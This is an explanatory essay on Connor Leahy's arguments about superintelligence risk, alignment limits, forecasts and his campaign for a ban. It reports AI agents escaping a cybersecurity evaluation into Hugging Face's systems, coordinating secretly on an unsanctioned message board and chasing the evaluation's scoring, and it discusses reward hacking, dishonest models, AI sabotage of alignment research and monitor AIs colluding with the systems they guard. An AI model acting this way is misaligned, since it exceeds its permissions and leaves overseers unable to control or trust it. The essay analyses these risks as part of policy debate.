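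*A layman friendly summary of alignment research* describes an active dispute over whether this distinction between superficial and deep alignment is sound. Some researchers expect that gradually improving existing methods will make good behaviour spread from familiar cases to new ones. One reader of *The Compendium* objected that avoiding problematic behaviour "does actually generalize in practice". A model that has learned to refuse help with one crime will often refuse help with another that was not in its training. The mask metaphor also implies that there is a particular mind underneath. "Simulators", an essay by Conjecture's own staff, had described a model trained only on text as having no aims of its own, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a hidden alien.

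Leahy's claim that the results are unreliable is better supported. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), by an alignment researcher, lists three problems that remained unsolved in March 2026. Models are still vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them, they are sometimes dishonest, and they engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The author considers them far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. But an immature technology would also be expected to have these failures, and they do not show that the people working on the problem cannot solve it.

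Interpretability research could, in principle, reveal what lies behind a model's outward behavior. In 2022 Leahy was hopeful about it and rejected the idea that neural networks are black boxes, saying, "There is so much structure inside of neural networks." He now stresses how little of that structure anyone understands. By August 2026, according to *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026), he thought understanding was falling further behind as models grew more complex. The two positions are compatible, because a network can be full of structure that researchers are too slow to find.

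The best reply is that safety may not require understanding the whole network. A bank can detect fraud without knowing everything about its customers, and researchers might find signs of deception in a model they mostly do not understand. They can also read what the model writes as it works through a problem, a technique called chain-of-thought monitoring. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* counts this among the best-performing techniques, though it rates them all far below the reliability standards of aviation or nuclear power. Like the chatbot's explanation in the stroke example, this written reasoning may not show what produced the answer.

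Many researchers hope that AI will do the remaining alignment research, but its work would be hard to check. If an AI proposes a way to control systems smarter than people, people have to judge whether it is right, and they could mistake a convincing error or deliberate sabotage for a solution. They could test the method on weaker models, but it might fail only on a model strong enough to resist correction.

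Others share this worry. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, makes the related point that current methods rely on human supervision, which people will not be able to provide reliably for superhuman models. The essay is still optimistic, and calls alignment a machine learning problem that researchers could study scientifically as models advanced. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* rejects the view that alignment is already good enough for AIs to "take it from here".

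In some fields, people can check work they could never have produced. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, for example, even if an AI wrote it. Alignment researchers can use this method for the parts of their problem that they can state precisely, but nobody has precisely stated what it means for a system to want what people want. People can also repeat an AI's experiments and have several models check each other's work. This would catch many mistakes, though it would help less if the models all shared the same flaw or had a reason to cooperate with each other.

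### Forecasts and what happened

Leahy has expected powerful AI soon for as long as he has spoken about it publicly. His forecasts do not all concern the same event, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Date | Forecast | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Conjecture plans for AGI within five years; even a 30% chance would justify this | To 2027 |
| December 2025 | Leading scientists estimate that superintelligence could arrive by 2030 or sooner | To 2030 |
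| April 2026 | Experts widely expect the first superintelligence in two to five years | 2028 to 2031 |
| August 2026 | Two to three years before the situation becomes catastrophic, as Ashby reports | 2028 to 2029 |

None of these periods has ended. In 2023 Leahy thought that programs like AutoGPT needed only more engineering to end the world. Companies have since done much of that engineering and now sell capable agents, so he was right that the design was important, but the catastrophe has not followed. When asked to defend an old podcast remark about the AI race, Leahy replied, "I think out-loud a lot, and I update a lot" (*All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*). That is a good reason not to treat his spoken estimates as exact.

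Researchers often state their pessimism as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Leahy was blunter when he said on The Inside View, "I expect to die. I expect this not to work out." His Canadian testimony was about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, so he can think survival would then be very unlikely and still hope that governments will stop anyone from building it.

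Leahy told the senators in April 2026 that it was rare to find an expert who thought superintelligence was more than ten years away. The available survey figures do not support this. According to the EA Crux Project, a website that compiles forecasts, the median expert estimate for AGI moved from 2061 in 2018 to 2047 in 2023. Half of the experts in 2023 therefore expected AGI in 2047 or later, and superintelligence is harder to achieve. Progress since then has been fast enough to change many minds, but for Leahy to be right, nearly all of them would have had to bring their estimates forward to 2036 or earlier within three years.

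There are also well-informed exceptions. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, the forecasters Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett debated when AI would transform the economy. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's estimate is 30 to 35 years or more, because he thinks the ability to act independently over long periods may be much harder to build than specialised intelligence. In another interview, Leahy limited his claim to most of the experts he speaks with. Because he spends his time with people worried about superintelligence, he will meet fewer people who think it is far away.

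Other sceptics question the reasoning behind short timelines. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant argues that they rest on a hidden assumption, such as that models will keep succeeding at increasingly creative tasks, and notes that a chatbot did poorly when asked for novel ideas. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which weakens that evidence, but the assumption may still fail in areas where answers are harder to check.

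Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then ran AI research at Meta, has long doubted that language models alone will reach human-level intelligence, but he agrees that such intelligence is coming. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes his reply to the extinction argument in a public debate: "If it's dangerous, we won't build it."

On timing, Leahy and his co-authors reply that nobody has a formal theory of intelligence that could set a limit for current methods, so people should go by the observation that AI keeps getting better at human tasks. This is a good reason not to rule out rapid progress, though a trend that no theory explains can also stop without warning. Leahy's answer to LeCun's reassurance is stronger, because that reassurance holds only if developers can recognise the danger in time and are willing to stop. Leahy told the senators that the companies are "delusionally optimistic"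 about keeping control, and that without regulation the most reckless of them will race ahead fastest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leahy used the incident as a central example in an interview the following month. In Ashby's summary of his account, an AI struggling with a test decided it would be easier to steal the answers from another company. OpenAI later discovered that several agents had been leaving each other messages and coordinating. Leahy connected this with reinforcement learning, which he said produces systems that lie, cheat and manipulate because they care only about their reward.

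METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. This confirms what Leahy said about coordination, and shows that it was on a larger scale than Ashby's summary suggests. But METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

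The correction does not much help OpenAI, because a student who studies the marking scheme may be looking for marks without correct answers, while one who steals the answers still wants to give correct ones. The agents' interest in scoring fits Leahy's worry about reward at least as well as theft would have. It doesn't establish that they cared only about scoring, because rewarding a behaviour in training makes it more common but doesn't necessarily make reward the system's only goal.

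The attack is good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents and fail to notice that supposedly separate systems are working together, but it is much weaker evidence that superintelligence would cause extinction. The agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what they had been asked to do, and METR's finding about their motive suggests a narrow interest in the evaluation rather than a bid for lasting power. They also cooperated, whereas Leahy had told Dasko to expect competition. Cooperation may be more worrying for people who hope to use AIs to guard other AIs, because the guards could join the systems they are supposed to watch.

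## What does Leahy want governments to do, and what do opponents answer?

If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a careful company cannot protect the public from what others build. Leahy therefore wants governments to make it illegal to build superintelligence anywhere. He told the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications that only law enforcement and the military have the force and jurisdiction to stop it.

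He also thinks regulation would help the science, because companies have little reason to work out how to write a safety case for superintelligence as long as they are allowed to build it without one. Requiring safety cases would create demand for the kind of research that Conjecture had struggled to fund. In Leahy's experience, the main obstacle is that most lawmakers he meets have never heard of the problem. Those who agree to meet him may be more sympathetic than the rest.

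### From a pause to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, eventually signed by more than 30,000 people, asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By October Leahy wanted much more than six months. In the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, he and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour wrote, "In a saner world, all AGI progress should have already stopped." Soon afterwards he took part in the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, where governments signed a declaration about AI's risks but set no binding limits.

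Some campaigners proposed a global compute cap because governments could measure it. Training a language model takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of word fragments the model reads. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 2 trillion fragments therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A regulator could forbid training runs above a chosen number of operations without judging how intelligent the resulting model would be. But the cap would have to keep falling if training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a developer could build a model under the same cap that would once have needed 32 times as much computation. The same proposal included a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an internationally governed institution that would research advanced AI and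 could halt development in an emergency.

Leahy's later demands are about superintelligence itself. At both Canadian hearings he asked the government to recognise it publicly as a security threat that could cause human extinction, and to start negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it. In December 2025 he also told the House of Commons committee that Canada should prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil. In April 2026 he replaced that last request with one for close monitoring and detailed scenario planning. He gave no reason for the change. He still supported a ban, since he told the senators the same evening that trying to build superintelligence should be illegal. Monitoring may be more useful to Canada because most of the danger it faces comes from systems built elsewhere.

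### Precursors and verification

Leahy doubts that anyone would recognise the first superintelligence in time, so he wants to ban the technologies that lead to it. He calls these precursors, and in December he named recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as one. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Alfour adds data centres, chips and the software that surrounds a model. He wanted a stop button in every data centre and limits on open release. He also warned that precursors are "a moving target", because superintelligence gets easier to build as technology improves.

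ControlAI has proposed a British regulator that would license developers of models above certain compute thresholds. It would also ban some abilities outright, including unauthorised self-copying, escape from a controlled environment and autonomous self-improvement. The ban on autonomous self-improvement would affect the leading companies immediately. A regulator would have to decide what level of human direction makes automated AI research acceptable, and neither Leahy nor Alfour told the committee what that level should be.

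Leahy calls the international part of the plan a "trust but verify" regime. Each country would promise not to build superintelligence, enforce that promise within its borders, and face sanctions for breaking it. He would begin with the United States and its allies and hopes to bring in hostile countries later.

Leahy told the Commons committee that nuclear inspectors benefit because uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to hide, and that data centres offer some of the same advantages. A published model offers none of them, and he conceded that export controls on software have rarely worked well. Even a willing company might struggle to comply. When Leahy once asked an employee of a large technology company whether it could shut down all its servers, the employee said no, because nobody there knew where they all were.

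Senator Duncan Wilson suspected that stopping superintelligence would be like "squeezing Jell-O", because companies would move to whichever countries accepted them. Leahy accepted that verification would not stop every rogue actor. He said countries should therefore reserve a right of self-defence, as they would against weapons of mass destruction. This is the most dangerous part of his plan. A government would have to act on signs of a precursor, such as a very large data centre, which might be used for ordinary business, and the suspected country might have nuclear weapons. Leahy did not say how much evidence a government would need before acting.

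Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary who testified beside him, did not expect every country to cooperate as needed. She preferred that like-minded countries pass compatible laws requiring companies to manage their risks, with some "no-go zones" for risks that would be unacceptable at any error rate. Her approach is easier to start, but it would not bind the countries that worried Wilson.

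### The attack on scaling policies

Leahy accuses AI companies of asking for trust while they race. He told the Commons committee that social media companies had grown too fast for governments to react and then lobbied against interference, and that AI companies were doing the same. He has particularly attacked responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to adding safeguards or stopping when its models reach stated danger levels. The company writes these rules, decides whether it has reached a danger level and can change the rules later.

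Leahy and Gabe directed much of their essay at the policies' supporters. They said that many people in AI safety, especially those close to Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the effective altruism movement, privately wanted AGI development to stop but publicly praised scaling policies because a halt seemed politically impossible. As a result, they argued, politicians heard that there was a safe way to continue, and people who asked for a halt looked like a fringe. The Alignment Research Center presented its version as a "pragmatic middle ground". Leahy and Gabe said that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, and that people who did this to keep their influence were lying for personal gain.

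One commenter defended supporters of scaling policies by comparing them to minimum-wage campaigners. Someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Similarly, a person could believe that a perfect society would pause AI and still think scaling policies are the best option available. This answers the suggestion that supporting a second-best policy is deceptive, but it doesn't excuse people who conceal their real view. The essay gives too few examples to show how many people did this.

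The commenter also called the word "lie" a rhetorical trick that left the other side defending a loaded term. Another reader replied that complaints about style were a way to avoid the argument. In the follow-up *On Lies and Liars*, the writer was disappointed by readers who insisted that lies of omission are not lies. OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agreed that people who hide their views make honesty harder for others, but thought the accusations of lying and cowardice were misplaced. OliviaJ had once held a very similar view, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington. Leahy's combative style had an obvious drawback, since he needed the public support of the people he was accusing.

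Events in 2026 tested Leahy's distrust of voluntary limits. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the company should halt development if it builds a model with "critical" hacking abilities. In August it announced that it could no longer rule these out in a forthcoming model. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post on ControlAI's blog. The company did slow down, but it alone decided what to pause and for how long. Bilge also points out that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one, and that a capable agent might escape during the test.

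### Would other countries go ahead?

At the Commons hearing, Mr. Hardy, an MP, asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and others did not. Alfour, who had 20 seconds to answer, said that stopping would not hurt Canada because no country could control a superintelligence. When Michael Barrett raised Russia and China, Alfour added that everyone would lose once superintelligence existed, but that until then a country could gain a great deal from stronger AI that it still controlled. Leahy likewise told another member that "there is no winning, ultimately, if superintelligence is built."

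Alfour's concession explains why the race is hard to stop. Suppose a country would gain 10 units from one more step and lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% expects to lose 50 units and should stop, while one that puts it at 0.5% expects to lose only 5 and should go on. Leahy's reply works for governments that share his view of the danger. The others would need to be convinced of the danger, or to have an agreement that made stopping in their interest.

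LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* presents a strong version of the objection. Chinese companies already work near the frontier, so if only the United States paused, the danger might not shrink but come from Chinese models instead. The paper describes two answers from AI safety advocates: slow China's development through policy, or make a deal. Leahy's regime is a deal backed by sanctions. He partly accepts the objection, and told the senators that he does not support slowing data centre construction, which he thinks would mainly move power outside the West.

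Leahy told MPs that rivals can cooperate, pointing out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed both a nuclear disarmament treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. The treaty shows that hostile states can reach an agreement. Under the protocol, manufacturers could sell substitutes for the chemicals, an advantage that an AI ban may lack. ControlAI's nearest equivalent is specialised AI, for uses such as medicine, but nobody knows how much of the expected profit companies could earn from it.

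The Spectator's *Can superintelligent AI be regulated?* (2026) treats the effort to regulate it as hubris and compares peers who discuss it to the emperor Caligula declaring war on the sea. But frontier training depends on scarce chips and huge buildings, which governments can find and regulate. The comparison will fit better if smaller machines can eventually do the same work.

### Who would gain from control?

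Some critics suspect that talk of extinction helps the largest AI companies by making their products sound powerful and by justifying rules that small rivals cannot afford. The worry about rules is reasonable, because a $5 million licence would be trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would take half the revenue of a company with $10 million. ControlAI's British plan would spare most small firms because it requires licences only above a compute threshold, but it could still hinder a new company trying to challenge the leaders.

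Leahy's other proposals would hurt the leading AI companies most. A ban would stop a project on which he says they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. He also told the Commons committee that the law should generally make developers, rather than users, liable for misuse, because developers are best able to prevent it. He worries about capture too, and warned MPs that business interests often corrupt the public institutions meant to give independent advice, because many staff at these institutions have lucrative offers from AI companies.

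A related objection is that central control of AI is more dangerous than AI itself. Governments that can inspect every data centre and decide who may train a model could use those powers against competitors or critics, and a monopoly on advanced AI would be worse still. An institution such as MAGIC is particularly open to this objection because it would keep developing the technology that everyone else had to give up. A ban that also applies to governments avoids that problem. Leahy answers that no government or company could control a superintelligence, so none would be a safe owner. This is persuasive about superintelligence, but the inspections and emergency powers needed to enforce the ban could still be abused. Leahy wants trustworthy democratic institutions to hold such powers, but has said less about how to keep those institutions trustworthy.

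### Progress and consent

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technology should progress as fast as possible, reject a ban on principle. People can die if slower progress delays a cure, and some accelerationists would accept AI as humanity's successor. Senator Paula Simons dismissed Leahy's campaign, saying she did not believe in "the Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. She put her questions to Laidlaw.

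Leahy replies that the public has not agreed to the risk. He told the senators that companies were exposing a "non-consenting public" to it, and that polls in Western countries show people do not want AI smarter than humans. This is a strong reply to anyone who would let machines replace humanity, because the people who would be replaced have the most at stake and could not reverse the decision. But it does not show how likely a catastrophe is, and voters might one day choose faster progress.

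Leahy does not want to stop all AI. He told MPs that he and Alfour enjoyed many existing applications and hoped for more powerful ones. He treats nuclear power, which he considers one of the most effective energy sources, as a precedent. Early enthusiasts wanted nuclear-powered aircraft and mining with nuclear bombs, and good power stations took decades of safety engineering and regulation. Leahy wants people to decide what technology is for, because he does not expect it to benefit them by default. He is less definite about what they should choose. When a senator asked about copyright, he said the place of human creativity in society was a deep question and he was not enough of a philosopher to answer it.

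### ControlAI's results

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* claims that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It counts more than 125 supporters in Britain and more than 30 in Canada. Leahy leads the American work, in which ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff. Most were evidently staff, since lgonza's May 2026 assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counts 18 members of Congress, plus staff in more than 90 offices.

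That assessment ranks the British campaign among the fastest of its kind. Its writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and took much of their data from ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. They report that about three staff won 125 signatures in 16 months, with no parliamentary contacts at the start. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Leahy had told the Canadian senators that over 100 "members of Parliament" were calling for binding rules, which is true only if the phrase includes peers and devolved members. The People's Pledge, an earlier campaign for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, but it had famous supporters and a far more familiar cause, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for a campaign of its size.

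Signatories of the British statement describe superintelligent AI as a threat to security and ask for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but the statement does not mention a ban, so their signatures do not show support for one. ControlAI is thus asking for less than it wants, much as supporters of scaling policies did. The criticism in Leahy's essay does not apply to ControlAI, however, because it also campaigns openly for a ban.

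There is some outside evidence of ControlAI's influence. Parallel Parliament (2026) records Lord Fairfax thanking the group for help with a speech on superintelligence in early January, and Lord Hunt thanking it for its support in a debate three weeks later. Lord Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium. Hersey (2026) reported that Liz Lloyd, a junior technology minister, dismissed the idea and said Britain would protect itself best by becoming a leader in developing and using AI.

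In March 2026 Alex Sobel and other MPs tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel later introduced a bill, drawn up by ControlAI, that would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law because they lack government backing and parliamentary time.

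ControlAI also has far less access to ministers than the industry does. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because ControlAI focuses on ordinary members of parliament, whose meetings do not appear in those records.

### Prohibition in late 2026

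In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares these to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Out-Law had expected such a bill to fail because the Trump administration and the Republican majority favoured AI development. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump can still veto a bill. No major federal bill on frontier AI has passed.

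Many people now want to slow AI down without prohibiting superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group, would delay superintelligence until 2040 but thinks people cannot prevent it altogether. At the United Nations in September, world leaders called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required practical solutions. The same week, ControlAI's chief executive, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

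Some company leaders also back a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed letting governments block risky training and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei's plan would limit the self-improvement that Leahy fears, but companies could still continue towards superintelligence after each wait, and Leahy wants them to stop.
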